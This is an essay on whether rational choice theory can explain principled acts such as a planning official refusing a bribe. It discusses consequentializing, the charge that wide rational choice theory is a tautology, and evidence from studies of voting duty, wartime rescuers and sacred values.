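Moral philosophers call the corresponding move "consequentializing". James Dreier's 1993 recipe for it, which Brown quotes in *Consequentialize This* (2011), is to build into the consequences whatever features of an action a moral theory treats as relevant. If a theory absolutely forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence that takes priority over all others. An agent who brings about the best consequences will then do exactly what the original theory requires. Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that this is possible for any plausible theory.

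If each sold decision counted as equally bad, the recipe would have the official sell one of her own decisions to stop two colleagues from selling theirs. Consequentializers usually avoid this by letting the ranking vary from person to person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, they say that each of us has a special responsibility for our own acts, so the official should prefer two colleagues' corruption to her own, even though an onlooker should not.

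Brown argues that the recipe has three limits:

- If each person has her own ranking, there is no single good that everyone ought to maximise. Brown thinks that a theory of this kind is no longer consequentialism.
- Some theories allow moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. An official with an absolute duty not to sell decisions and an equally absolute duty to pay for her brother's operation might face one. But in any finite set of options that someone has ranked completely, at least one is as good as any other.
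- Some theories make an option's status depend on what else is available. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the wellbeing of every alternative. From options worth 100, 80 and 120, a person may choose the 100 or the 120 but not the 80. From options worth 100, 80 and 60, she may choose the 80. No fixed ranking puts 80 both below 100 and level with it.

Dreier replies that theories with unavoidable wrongdoing are implausible anyway, while Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which each option ranks below some other. Brown's point about separate rankings matters a great deal to whether all morality consists in maximising one thing, but much less here, because the economist only wants a utility function for the official. Brown's third limit applies to Sen's dinner guest, who won't take the last apple.

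### Which differences may count

The economist could still represent the guest by counting the last apple as a separate outcome. Broome asked in *Weighing Goods* (1991) how far such redescription may go. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because heights frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the Alps, he picks the Alps, since staying at home would be cowardly.

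Maurice's preferences seem circular. He can reply that staying at home after turning down a climb is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. But if people may divide up outcomes however they like, nobody's preferences are ever circular, and requiring consistency rules nothing out. Broome's answer was that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

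Suppose one official refuses all bribes, while another refuses bribes in brown envelopes but accepts the same sums in white ones. An economist can represent both officials' preferences with utility functions by treating the colour of the envelope as part of the outcome. To say that only the first official is reasonable, the economist has to judge that selling a decision is worth caring about and the colour of an envelope isn't. Someone who agrees with Hume that no preference is unreasonable in itself can't make this judgement. The first official's consistency therefore does little to show that she is reasonable, unless she also has reasons to care about the difference her ranking depends on.

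### Generous choices that fit a utility function

Experimenters can test whether people's choices are consistent enough for a utility function to represent. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), the economists James Andreoni and John Miller had 176 students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. Each student did this at least eight times, with between 40 and 100 tokens each time. The experimenters varied what a token was worth, so that it might be worth three points to a student who kept it and only one to the partner who received it, or the reverse. Each point was worth ten cents.

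The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is a test of whether some utility function could fit a set of choices. Suppose a student divides 60 tokens between herself and a partner, each token worth one point to whoever gets it. She chooses 50 points for herself and 10 for her partner, although she could have chosen 15 for herself and 35 for her partner with tokens to spare. She then divides 40 tokens, each worth three points if she keeps it and one if she passes it. This time she chooses 15 and 35, although she could have chosen 50 and 10 with tokens to spare. No utility function in which more points are better fits both choices.

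About 98% of students made choices that fitted a utility function exactly or very nearly, whereas most people choosing at random would have broken the axiom. About 23% kept everything, whatever the prices. Another 14% always gave themselves and their partners equal points, and 6% always gave the tokens to whoever would get more for them. The other students mixed these patterns, but were also mostly consistent.

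This is good evidence that unselfish choices can be as orderly as selfish ones, and against the view that generosity is simply a lapse from rationality. But the stakes were small and the students only had to share money, so the experiment doesn't test whether they had a principle they would keep at any price.

The utility function also doesn't show why the students gave. A student who always equalised the points might have had a taste for equal outcomes, or might have thought that she had no right to more than her partner. Economists would assign her the same function in either case, one that equals the smaller of the two payoffs.

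### What the numbers leave open about motive

An observer can't even tell from the official's record how strong her principle is. If she has refused every offer up to fifty million, her choices fit a strict priority of honesty over money, but they also fit a utility function on which her honesty is worth sixty million. If she refused larger offers, that figure would have to rise, but some finite figure would always fit. To conclude that she would refuse any sum, the observer has to know something about how she thinks, for instance that she doesn't consider the size of an offer relevant.

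A utility function also doesn't show whether the ranking of outcomes explains which acts are wrong or the reverse. Philosophers who dislike consequentializing object that a promise-breaker ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his word because breaking it is wrong, not the other way around. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes how to "Kantianize" a utilitarian, by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the most happiness. If matching verdicts proved that the official was secretly a maximiser, they would equally prove that the utilitarian was secretly a follower of Kant. Some who use the method admit that it is only a way of representing a theory. Seth Lazar, for example, has said that he consequentializes his own theory only so that he can apply decision theory to it.

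The economist's claim is therefore true in a limited sense. When the official knows what she is being offered, she acts as if she were maximising a utility function, and her refusal breaks no rule of consistency. But the function doesn't show why she ranks refusing first, and it describes equally well the colleague who fears prison, as long as he expects to be caught.

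## The objection that the wider concept explains nothing

If the official's choices are consistent, a utility function will fit them whether she takes the bribe or refuses it, so the function doesn't explain why she refused. Some critics think theories that widen the concept of rationality have the same problem. If refusing shows that she had strong reasons to refuse, and accepting would have shown that she had strong reasons to accept, then citing her strong reasons doesn't explain her choice.

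The charge threatens both Boudon, who explained actions and beliefs by people's reasons, and rational choice theorists who count following a norm among the benefits that people pursue. The German sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp brought the charge against Boudon, but other scholars consider the theory Opp defends just as empty.

### Reasons found afterwards

Opp (2014), in *The Explanation of Everything*, starts from an idea of the philosopher of science Karl Popper, that a theory explains more the more possible events it rules out. The claim that frustrated people act aggressively would explain more if it specified which frustrations lead to which kinds of aggression, because it could then turn out wrong in more ways. Opp's argument against Boudon runs as follows:

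1. The more a theory rules out, the more it explains.
2. In Boudon's theory, people accept a belief because they have good reasons for it, but Boudon gives no general rule for which reasons lead to which belief.
3. Without such a rule, an investigator who knows all of a person's other beliefs cannot work out what she will conclude. If he already knows her conclusion, he can always pick out something else she believes and call it her reason.
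4. So Boudon's theory rules out little, and explains little.

Opp illustrates this with Swiss tennis fans who believe that Roger Federer will win the next Wimbledon. They also believe that he was among the top five players some months earlier, that he is better on grass than his rivals, that unemployment is lower in Switzerland than in Britain, and that he is married. Anyone can see that his form and his skill on grass are their reasons and that his marriage isn't. But Opp argues that we see this because we know about tennis, and that Boudon's theory gives us no way to tell which beliefs are the reasons.

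Boudon could answer that ordinary standards of evidence separate good reasons from bad ones. Skill on grass makes a win at Wimbledon more likely, and being married doesn't. This seems a fair answer for tennis, but it works less well where people disagree about what counts as evidence for what. Boudon took from Weber the explanation that Roman peasants rejected Christianity because they depended on the weather, and nature seemed to them too erratic for a single will to control. But if the peasants had been the first to convert, an investigator could have explained that too. People at the mercy of the weather have a good reason to want one all-powerful god to pray to, instead of guessing which of many they have offended.

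Boudon adds that Christianity became more attractive to peasants once it had many saints, who made it more like a polytheistic religion. This is better evidence, since peasants who disliked the idea of a single will should have welcomed anything that diluted it. But peasants merely attached to their old customs would have welcomed the saints too.

Opp thinks that Boudon made his problem worse by allowing that emotions sometimes produce beliefs. In Boudon's example, Iago gives Othello evidence that his wife is unfaithful, but Othello finds it convincing only because he is jealous. Boudon gives no rule for when emotion, rather than good reasons, explains a belief. An investigator who finds no good reasons behind a belief can therefore attribute it to emotion or suppose that he hasn't looked hard enough, and can keep the theory either way.

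Opp doubts that asking people for their reasons would be enough to solve the problem, because people rationalise what they have done and give answers that make them look good. Boudon himself thought that people are usually only half aware of their reasons. Opp concludes that Boudon offers what the sociologist Robert Merton called an orienting hypothesis, which identifies a kind of cause to look for, in this case people's beliefs, without specifying which cause has which effect.

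### Prediction and comparison

The sociologist Gianluca Manzo raises a related difficulty in *Reason-based explanations and analytical sociology* (Manzo, 2012). He points out that a theorist who assumes self-interest can make a prediction in advance. If the developer's money is untraceable, he will predict that the official takes it, and if she refuses, he knows that he was wrong and by how much. A theorist who admits every kind of reason has no such benchmark, because before the offer the official might have strong reasons for either answer. Manzo therefore says that Boudon has, strictly speaking, a framework for building explanations rather than a theory.

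Manzo distinguishes this loss from the danger that investigators will keep adjusting the reasons until they fit, which data can guard against. An investigator who attributes a reason to the official can look for independent signs that she has it, and drop the explanation if he finds none. But he can do this only after he has something to explain, and the result holds only for her, so it doesn't help him predict what the next official will do.

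Boudon read a draft of Manzo's paper and replied that a reconstruction of someone's reasons is itself a theory, made up of facts and accepted laws. He wrote that nobody can prove a theory true, only "that one theory is better than another", so anyone who dislikes his explanation should find a better one.

Boudon's treatment of magic shows how such a comparison can work. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought people who perform rain rituals are only expressing their wish for rain. The anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl thought they reason by different rules and are less troubled by contradictions. The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought they are applying the best theory of nature available to them. Boudon reports that Africans who had converted to Christianity still believed in magic and explained that their new religion offered no such remedies for everyday troubles, which is hard to reconcile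 with Wittgenstein's view. He also reports that, contrary to what Lévy-Bruhl's followers would expect, magical practices were more common in Europe in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries than in the fourteenth, and more common in its more modern regions.

Manzo is right that Boudon's reply doesn't restore prediction. But facts that a theorist didn't use to build his theory can test it almost as well as a prediction can, and Boudon says scholars discovered some of the facts about magic long after Durkheim. Boudon's explanation of why people condemn corruption has no such support.

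Boudon himself accused other social scientists of empty explanation, complaining that those who explain behaviour by a "primitive mentality", or by the ingrained dispositions that the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called *habitus*, invent causes to fit the case. He noted that an authoritarian upbringing can produce either an authoritarian or a liberal adult. He preferred to explain differences in belief by differences in people's circumstances, such as whether they have learned how energy changes form, because an investigator can check those circumstances separately. This gives him a partial answer to Opp. If people's reasons depend on their knowledge and circumstances, people who know different things should reach predictably different conclusions.

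Manzo would go further and look for what he calls reason triggers, conditions that make a particular set of reasons likely to occur to people. He cites research in which people who compare themselves with those above them tend to envy them, and then see them as cold and calculating. A sociologist could use this to predict that the official's poorer neighbours will believe the developer got rich through corruption.

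This remedy creates a problem for Boudon, however. If envy makes the neighbours suspect the developer, they may have reasons, but those reasons look more like Othello's than an impartial spectator's. The better a trigger such as envy predicts what people believe, regardless of their evidence, the less their reasons seem to explain those beliefs.

### Leaving motives out

The Swedish sociologist Peter Hedström draws a more radical conclusion in a chapter of the volume that Manzo edited, where he gives up his earlier view that explanations in social science must refer to people's reasons. He argues that researchers rarely have reliable information about what was in people's minds when they acted, and that different people do the same thing for different reasons. He illustrates this with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Some residents may move out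 because they are prejudiced, and others because they fear that their houses will lose value, but the neighbourhood changes in the same way as long as they all leave in response to the same change.

Hedström's approach could explain why a planning office stays honest. If new staff copy their colleagues, it may not matter whether each of them does so from principle, from fear or to fit in. But motives matter when circumstances change. Insurance against falling house prices would persuade the residents who are worried about prices to stay, but not the prejudiced ones. Similarly, a researcher who knows only that the staff refuse bribes can't tell which of them would still refuse if the town abolished its inspections.

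### Opp's wide theory

Opp thinks the solution is a theory with a definite rule for combining causes, and he proposes two from social psychology. According to one of them, balance theory, people are uncomfortable when they disagree with those they like, and try to remove the discomfort with as little change as possible. If the official's friends in the office all think bribes are harmless, the theory predicts that she will adopt their view or stop being friends with them. It therefore rules out some outcomes, as Opp requires. But it seems to be wrong about an official who goes on liking her colleagues and still thinks they shouldn't take bribes, unless some other friendship or belief offsets their influence.

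The other theory is a version of expected utility theory that uses the person's own estimates of values and probabilities. Opp regards it as a form of rational choice theory, which he divides into a narrow and a wide version. In the narrow version, people are selfish and have accurate beliefs. In the wide version, they may want anything, including other people's welfare or the satisfaction of following a norm. Their beliefs may be false, and they choose what seems best to them.

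Opp gives an equation for a member of a tribe who is deciding whether to join a rain ceremony:

SEU(join) = p₁ × U(following the norm) − p₂ × U(penalties for staying away) + p₃ × U(company) + p₄ × U(enjoying the dance)

SEU stands for subjective expected utility. Each p is how probable the person thinks a consequence is if he joins, and each U is how much that consequence matters to him. Opp subtracts penalties because they count against joining. Opp puts the hope of rain in a separate equation, as one of the things that make people like the dance. Staying away has its own equation, and the person chooses the option with the higher total.

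Some invented numbers show what the norm adds. Suppose a man values following the norm at 6, company at 4, enjoying the dance at 2, a quiet afternoon at 5 and being punished at −8. If he joins the dance, he will certainly follow the norm, have company and avoid punishment, and he has an even chance of enjoying himself, so the total is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11. If he stays at home, he gets his quiet afternoon but has an even chance of being punished, so the total is 5 − 4 = 1, and he therefore joins.

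But he would also join if the norm meant nothing to him, since the total would still be 5 against 1. So his presence at the ceremony is no evidence that he cares about the norm. Now suppose he would dance alone and nobody would know if he stayed at home. Joining is worth 6 + 1 = 7 if he cares about the norm and 1 if he doesn't, while the quiet afternoon is worth 5 either way. The utility of following the norm affects what he does only in this second case.

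### Whether the wide theory is a tautology

Suppose a wide theorist explains the official's refusal by saying that keeping her rule has more utility for her than fifty million. If we ask how he knows, he may point out that she refused. His explanation then amounts to saying that she refused because she preferred to refuse. If she had taken the money, he would have said that the rule had less utility for her, so neither choice could have shown him to be wrong.

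Boudon made a similar complaint about voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so a narrow theorist should predict that nobody will vote. Since millions of people do, wide theorists add further benefits, such as the satisfaction of doing one's duty. Boudon thought this was rescuing the theory after it had failed. Opp replies that the general theory never restricted what people might want, so it is excluding duty that is arbitrary.

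Opp is right that including duty among people's motives is not suspicious. But a theory that permits every motive and every belief about the facts rules out little except inconsistent choices. Any other prediction a wide theorist makes comes from what he has found out about the motives of particular people.

In *Contending Conceptions of the Theory of Rational Action* (1999), Opp rejects the objection that the wide version is "tautological, circular, empty or trivial". He also rejects the objections that nobody can measure preferences and that the wide version makes prediction difficult. In 2014 he wrote that researchers must determine empirically which motives are at work, and that this rules out circular reasoning.

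The answer is sound up to a point. If an investigator measures how much the man cares about the norm before the ceremony, the equation can turn out to be false. But the measurement has to be independent, and Opp had argued against Boudon that people's own accounts of their reasons are unreliable. Their accounts of how much they care about norms are at least as unreliable. Nearly all planning officials, including those who take bribes, would say in a survey that they would never take one.

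Opp's theories also restrict the relevant causes less than he suggests. He says the belief that apples are healthy doesn't help explain why people believe in rain rituals, because they see no connection between the two. Boudon could say the same about Federer's marriage. Unlike Boudon, Opp has a rule for adding up the causes once he has found them, but both have to find out what people consider relevant.

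The risk of tautology is clearest where Opp argues that Boudon was a utility maximiser without knowing it. Boudon said that people who accept a general norm of fairness also accept what follows from it. Opp asks why they would do so unless they found inconsistency unpleasant, and concludes that they choose the belief that is best for them. He treats having better reasons for a belief as being better off for holding it. But someone who learns the ending of a film she was about to see has excellent reasons for a belief that spoils her evening. Opp could say that denying the evidence would have been more unpleasant. Unless he has separate evidence of that unpleasantness, he can only infer it from her accepting the belief.

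Demeulenaere had already called the appeal to preferences close to a tautology. In the volume edited by Manzo, he finds a similar fault in the appeal to reasons, because researchers tend to pick reasons that fit. Jens Harbecke (2024) suggests why both faults are hard to avoid. In *Rational Choice Theory Between Causation and Explanation*, he reconstructs a historical analysis on which scholars have mostly used rational choice theory as a methodological principle and rarely as a deep empirical theory. A principle such as "look for what made this seem the best option" can be very useful to a researcher, but no refusal or acceptance could count against it, so none can confirm it either.

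Demeulenaere also thought that theorists who only describe behaviour should drop the word "rational". Opp would agree. In his essay *Dump the Concept of Rationality Into the Deep Ocean*, he recommends giving up the concept because its definition is unclear.

### Goldthorpe's narrower theory

The British sociologist John Goldthorpe takes the opposite course and limits what the theory covers. His *Rational Action Theory for Sociology* (1998) compares versions of the theory by how much rationality they require, whether they focus on people's situations or their mental processes, and whether they claim to cover all action.

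Goldthorpe does not demand much rationality, since he allows that people may act on false beliefs if they have good reasons for them in their situation. But he still holds that rational action aims at outcomes, and that a rational agent weighs the costs and benefits of her options in light of her goals. He wants sociologists to study her situation, especially the information available to her, rather than build an elaborate psychology. He accepts that they will usually reconstruct actions after the event, but he holds that other researchers can still test and refute their reconstructions.

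For Goldthorpe, the result is a special theory, which explains some actions and not others. When people do something that doesn't fit, he thinks sociologists should treat it as a problem that calls for real theoretical development, rather than add a motive to save the theory.

On Goldthorpe's account, the official's refusal falls outside the theory because she knows that refusing will achieve nothing. An advantage of his position is that it makes such a case visible as an exception, whereas a wide theorist who assigns her a utility for honesty may never notice that she differs in kind from the developer. Goldthorpe keeps Weber's distinction, although his theory covers only one side of it.

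The limit holds only if Goldthorpe is strict about what counts as an outcome. Some economists build the principle into the consequences, so that "she did not sell the decision" is itself an outcome. On that view, the official aims at outcomes like everybody else, and the theory becomes general again. The limit also does not explain why she refused, so anyone who says she did so because of her values still has to show it.

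### What either side must supply

To escape the charge, a theorist of either kind must measure the agent's commitment to the value before she acts. *Sociological rational choice theory* describes a similar contrast between "thin" models of action, which leave motives open, and "thick" ones, which specify them in advance. The theorist must also make a prediction that someone who considered only the agent's interests would not make. A measure alone isn't enough, because the official and her frightened colleague might both score highly on honesty and both refuse.

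Suppose that an investigator asks the staff of many planning offices, long before any offer, whether there is a sum for which they would sell a decision. Later, each of them receives an offer that nobody could trace, and the offers differ in size. The theories then lead to different expectations:

- If interest alone decides, the size of the offer will matter and the earlier answers won't.
- If people weigh honesty against money, and honesty has a fixed utility for each of them as the norm does in Opp's equation, the earlier answers will matter. But fewer people will refuse as the offers rise, even among those who said that no sum would do.
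- If some people hold the value unconditionally, refusals among them will stay level as the offers rise.

No investigator could bribe officials like this, and a level line up to fifty million would still be consistent with a very high price for honesty. The investigator would learn more if larger offers made people *more* determined to refuse, because a fixed utility for honesty could not produce that reversal. Psychologists have looked for it in experiments. A wide theorist might then say that large bribes are more insulting and that avoiding an insult also has utility. This would be a legitimate explanation if he had measured how insulting people found the offers and predicted the reversal from that. If he thought of the insult only after seeing the result, he would be doing what Opp accused Boudon of.

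Boudon's followers would have to say beforehand which principle people hold and what else it should lead them to object to. Boudon suggested that citizens condemn corruption because they believe officials should serve the public. If he is right, people who accept that principle when asked about it in general should also object when a minister quietly gives her nephew a job, even if he is the best candidate and the appointment costs taxpayers nothing. People who condemn corruption only to protect their money should not mind.

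## Tests of whether people act on unconditional values

Researchers have studied situations in which people say they follow a principle however much they have to give up. If people hold a value unconditionally, having to give up more or having less chance of achieving anything should affect them no more than a larger bribe would affect a planning official who refuses bribes on principle.

To show that people act on unconditional values, an investigator has to find that costs, odds and side payments hardly matter to people committed to the value but do matter to others. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one variable, such as cost, depends on another, such as commitment.

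### The voting paradox

Most of this research concerns voting. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that a rational citizen votes only if she expects to gain more from it than it costs her. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook expanded his formula to

R = pB − C + D

Here R is the citizen's net reward for voting, p is the probability that her vote decides the election, B is how much better off she would be if her party won, and C is the time and trouble it takes her to vote. D is whatever she gets from the act of voting itself, whoever wins. She votes if R is positive.

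Without D, she should almost never vote. The sociologist Clemens Kroneberg (2017), in *Voter Participation in Democracies*, illustrates this with a p of one in a hundred million. If a citizen would be €10,000 better off under her party, pB is a hundredth of a cent. If she values the half hour it takes to vote at €5, she would have to gain €500 million from her party's victory for voting to be worthwhile. Yet in Western democracies most of the electorate usually votes in national elections.

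Some theorists have tried to solve the paradox without D. Richard Jankowski suggested that voters are altruists. If a citizen thinks her party's programme would be worth a billion euros to the country, and counts everybody's gain as her own, then pB comes to €10 and she should vote. But Kroneberg points out that some people vote for a party that cannot win, or vote when they already know the result, and an altruist would have no reason to do either.

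People also seem to pay little attention to p, the probability that their vote is decisive, even when it isn't tiny. When American workers vote on whether to form a union, so few people take part that one vote has a real chance of deciding the result. In *Taking Civic Duty Seriously*, the political scientist Christopher Achen cites the economist Hank Farber's finding that 80% of voters in these elections ignore that chance and just vote.

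Riker and Ordeshook's solution was D, which included the satisfactions of complying with the norm that citizens should vote, showing loyalty to the political system and expressing support for a party, among others. But an investigator who knows only that voting costs €5 can assign a D of more than €5 to everyone who votes and less than €5 to everyone who stays at home, and he will never be wrong. The retrospective *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006) acknowledges that D raised the question of whether it made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology. Opp's demand that researchers measure motives independently applies here.

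Even a measured D is just another benefit that enough money can outweigh. A citizen who values her sense of duty at €50 will vote in the rain but stay home if someone offers her €60 not to vote.

### Voters with a sense of duty

Blais and Achen (2018), in *Civic Duty and Voter Turnout*, propose that some citizens vote because they think they ought to, and others because they care enough about who wins to want to express that preference. On this account, a citizen abstains only if neither reason applies.

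Blais and Achen tested this on a panel of 1,200 Americans whom the polling firm YouGov interviewed several times around the 2008 presidential election. Nearly everyone will agree that good citizens vote, so Blais and Achen gave people an attractive alternative. The researchers told respondents that some people feel they should vote in every election, however they feel about the candidates, while others feel free to vote or not. They then asked whether voting was "first and foremost" a duty or a choice for the respondent personally. Half the panel chose duty. Blais and Achen used the answers from January, ten months before the election, so people could not be inventing a duty to explain why they had voted. In October, 70% gave the same answer as in January on a four-point scale.

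The table shows how many reported voting, for the people with the weakest and strongest sense of duty.

| How much they cared who won | No sense of duty | Strong sense of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all or a little | 16% | 81% |
| Somewhat | 49% | 90% |
| A lot | 73% | 92% |

Turnout was higher among people who cared a lot about the result than among those who cared little, by 57 points for people with no sense of duty and 11 points for people with a strong one. The second gap is smaller partly because turnout can't rise above 100%. But the figures also fit surprisingly well with the idea that duty and preference are two separate routes to voting, so that a person with a strong sense of duty abstains only if both fail to move her. Among people who cared little, 84% of those with no sense of duty abstained and 19% of the dutiful did, so duty failed for about 23% of the dutiful (0.19 ÷ 0.84).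 Preference failed for 27% of people who cared a lot. Both should therefore fail for about 6% of dutiful people who cared a lot, which gives a turnout of 94%, against the 92% in the table. If duty and preference each simply added to a person's inclination to vote, the standard statistical model would put that group's turnout at over 99%.

The 81% is uncertain because it comes from about ten people, since hardly anyone felt a strong duty but didn't care who won. Illness and accidents also keep some people from voting, which would limit turnout even among the keenest voters. When Blais and Achen allowed for age, education, interest in politics and party loyalty, the effect of caring about the result almost vanished among the most dutiful, but in a simpler analysis about two fifths of it remained. They found the same pattern in other American surveys, including some that checked official records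 of who had voted, and in Canada and Japan. Wang (2016), in *Choice Preference, Civic Duty and Voter Turnout*, likewise found that people with a strong sense of duty hardly consider their preferences among parties and candidates.

The most telling study of the costs of voting, as opposed to a voter's stake in who wins, is by the economist Stephen Knack, who combined American election surveys from the 1980s with weather records. Rain reduced turnout among people with a weak sense of duty and had no detectable effect on people with a strong one. This is good evidence because the weather doesn't depend on people's sense of duty. In *The calculus of voting*, Blais, Young and Lapp (2000) tested the effects of the chance of casting the deciding vote (p), the benefit of one's preferred side winning (B) and the cost of voting (C) in Canada. Kroneberg reports that they found significant effects only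 on people with a weak sense of duty. In the German federal election of 2002, however, Harald Schoen and Jürgen Falter found that party loyalty and interest in politics still mattered to dutiful voters, though less than to others.

Rain is a minor inconvenience, and a citizen who would give up at most €50 to fulfil a duty to vote would still go out in it. A voter who ignores the weather may therefore have an unconditional sense of duty or merely a fairly strong but limited one. Nobody in these surveys had to give up anything close to a year's salary to vote.

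### The model of frame selection

If dutiful people ignore costs, an explanation should specify what happens in their minds when they do. Kroneberg's answer is the model of frame selection, an influential theory in German sociology. It divides an action into three selections:

- The agent selects a frame, which is her idea of what kind of situation she is in. For example, she realises that it is election day.
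- She selects a script, which is her idea of how people behave in that kind of situation. Her script for election day may include the norm that citizens vote.
- She selects an action, such as going to the polling station.

She can make each selection automatically or by reflecting. If she reflects on what to do, she compares the expected utilities of her options, as in ordinary rational choice theory. If she acts automatically, she simply follows the script, and costs and benefits don't come into it. Which of these happens depends on a condition. Where the situation is clear and she has time to think, she follows the norm automatically if

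a ≥ 1 − k/U

Here a, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly the norm is active in her mind, which depends on how deeply she has internalised it and how readily the situation reminds her of it. k is the effort of reflecting, and U is how much is at stake for her in making the right choice.

Suppose that k is 1 and U is 4, so the threshold is 0.75. A citizen whose norm has a strength of 0.8 votes without deliberating, while one whose norm has a strength of 0.6 considers whether voting is worthwhile. Suppose a friend then invites them both on a weekend trip that leaves that morning. If this raises U to 20, the threshold rises to 0.95 and both citizens will consider whether to vote.

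So the model predicts indifference to costs only while little is at stake. The developer's fifty million would push the threshold so close to 1 that practically any official would reflect. Her decision would then depend on why she held the norm. Kroneberg expects a norm held out of habit to give way easily once a person reflects on it. If she holds it for reasons she finds convincing, which he calls a value-rational conviction, she may reflect and conclude that she is still bound.

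### Testing the model on voters

Kroneberg first tested whether incentives matter less to people who have internalised the norm of voting more deeply. He used a survey of 1,002 randomly chosen voters before the 1995 state election in North Rhine-Westphalia and a survey of 989 students around the 1993 Canadian federal election. Most of the German voters answered again after the election. He measured the norm with questions such as whether people would feel guilty if they didn't vote.

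Students who found voting most troublesome were about 0.93 standard deviations less inclined to vote than those who found it least troublesome, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between two people's inclinations. But this is an average, and the effect of incentives varied with how deeply people had internalised the norm. In both surveys, incentives strongly affected people who had barely internalised it. Among those who had internalised it most deeply, none of the eleven estimated effects differed reliably from zero, and the largest was about a third of a standard deviation.

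An effect that doesn't differ reliably from zero may still exist, particularly in a sample with few abstainers. The German respondents also overreported voting. Nearly 89% of those interviewed after the election said they had voted, while official turnout was 64%. Part of the gap probably arose because nonvoters dropped out of the survey, but if people who feel a duty to vote are also the most ashamed to admit staying at home, the survey would overstate how consistently they vote. Kroneberg also found that the attitudes and habits of a person's family and friends were strongly associated with whether she voted, but he could not tell whether they reminded her of the norm or whether she was afraid of what they would say.

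He found no evidence that anyone behaved as Downs's formula requires. Even among people who cared little about the norm, those who expected their vote to matter showed no sign of caring more about the stakes, as they would if they multiplied p by B.

To test whether people hold the norm from habit or conviction, Kroneberg reanalysed an experiment by André Blais and Robert Young. During the 1993 campaign, students in some classes at two Canadian universities heard a ten-to-twelve-minute presentation on the voting paradox. It explained the costs and benefits of voting and how unlikely one vote is to matter, but it didn't mention duty or tell anyone what to do. The presentation lowered turnout among the students who heard it by about seven percentage points, from 77% to 70%. It barely changed their views of p and B, and only a small part of the fall came from a change in how they saw the costs.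 Blais and Young attributed about half of the fall to a weaker sense of duty.

Some of the students, then, gave up a duty they had probably thought of as binding after a short presentation on costs and benefits. Among the 479 students who had answered questions beforehand, the presentation hardly affected those who had not voted in a referendum the year before. Those who had voted were more inclined to vote again, but the presentation nearly eliminated this difference. Kroneberg took this to mean that it had interrupted a habit. Other students believed both before and after the presentation that democracy can survive only if a large majority of citizens vote, and it made them more inclined to vote, by about 0.45 standard deviations.

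This seems to be the pattern of a value-rational conviction, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Kroneberg selected students who still held the belief after the presentation. Students who kept it despite hearing the presentation may have been more determined voters to begin with than the believers in the other classes. The bias may be small, since about 70% of the believers who heard the presentation kept their belief, compared with 76% of those who didn't hear it.

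The belief is also about a consequence, though not one that a single voter can bring about. Boudon claimed that his notion of axiological rationality resolved the voting paradox, and the belief looks like the sort of strong reason he had in mind. When Blais and a colleague interviewed voters in Montreal, 78 said they voted mainly from duty, and 71 of these agreed that people who believe in democracy should vote for that reason. The interviewer read them this statement, so they may not have thought of it before.

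### Rescuers in the Second World War

The rescue of Jews from the Nazis is a much harder test, because in many places rescuers risked their own lives and their families'. Kroneberg, Yaish and Stocké (2010) applied the model of frame selection to these rescues in *Norms and rationality in electoral participation and in the rescue of Jews*. They found that people with strong feelings of social responsibility disregarded the risks of helping, while the risks did influence others. An earlier version, *Norms or rationality* (Kroneberg, Stocké and Yaish, 2006), included a third test, in which families with high educational ambitions disregarded their children's chances of completing a demanding type of school. This last case suggests some caution about the word "norm", since an ambition can make people ignore the odds just as a duty can.

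The finding on rescuers agrees with other accounts of how rescues began. According to Yad Vashem's *The rescuer self*, most rescuers had not planned to help until a friend or acquaintance asked them, and they thought about the person in trouble rather than the danger. They might begin by smuggling food into a ghetto and end by sheltering somebody for years. In the model's terms, the request activated the norm of helping when the first step looked manageable. But the danger grew afterwards, and people who hid someone for years had plenty of time to reflect on it.

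Evidence on rescuers is weaker than evidence on voters in one respect. Blais and Achen measured people's sense of duty ten months before they acted on it, but nobody surveyed Europeans in 1938 about how responsible they felt for strangers. Many rescuers died along with the people they hid, and those who lived to describe their motives may have come to believe they had never hesitated.

The same approach could apply to the official's situation, because accepting a bribe is a crime. *The interplay of moral norms and instrumental incentives in crime causation* (Kroneberg, Heintze and Mehlkop 2010) argues that earlier tests of whether criminals weigh costs and benefits gave inconsistent results because they left out moral norms. A test that averages over people who would never consider a crime and people looking for an opportunity will underestimate how much punishment matters to the second group.

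### Paying people to give up a sacred value

Voters and rescuers had to make sacrifices, whereas the developer offers the official a reward. Psychologists have tested rewards most directly in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everybody in the analysis opposed the compromises the researchers described. Some also said they would oppose any trade over the issue, however great the benefit to their people. The researchers called these people moral absolutists, and they made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

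The researchers then described a hypothetical peace deal and varied it at random, so that each version went to a third of the participants. One experiment with settlers used these versions:

- In the basic deal, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, take in no refugees and live beside a Palestinian state.
- In the sweetened deal, the United States would also give Israel a billion dollars a year for a hundred years.
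- In the symbolic deal, there was no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

People who opposed the compromise without being absolutists reacted to the sweetener of money as an economist would expect, becoming less outraged and less inclined to support violent opposition. Absolutists became angrier and more favourable to violence. This pattern appeared in every experiment with settlers and students, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.007 for support for violence and p < 0.003 for outrage). Absolutists among the refugees reacted in the same way as the other absolutists.

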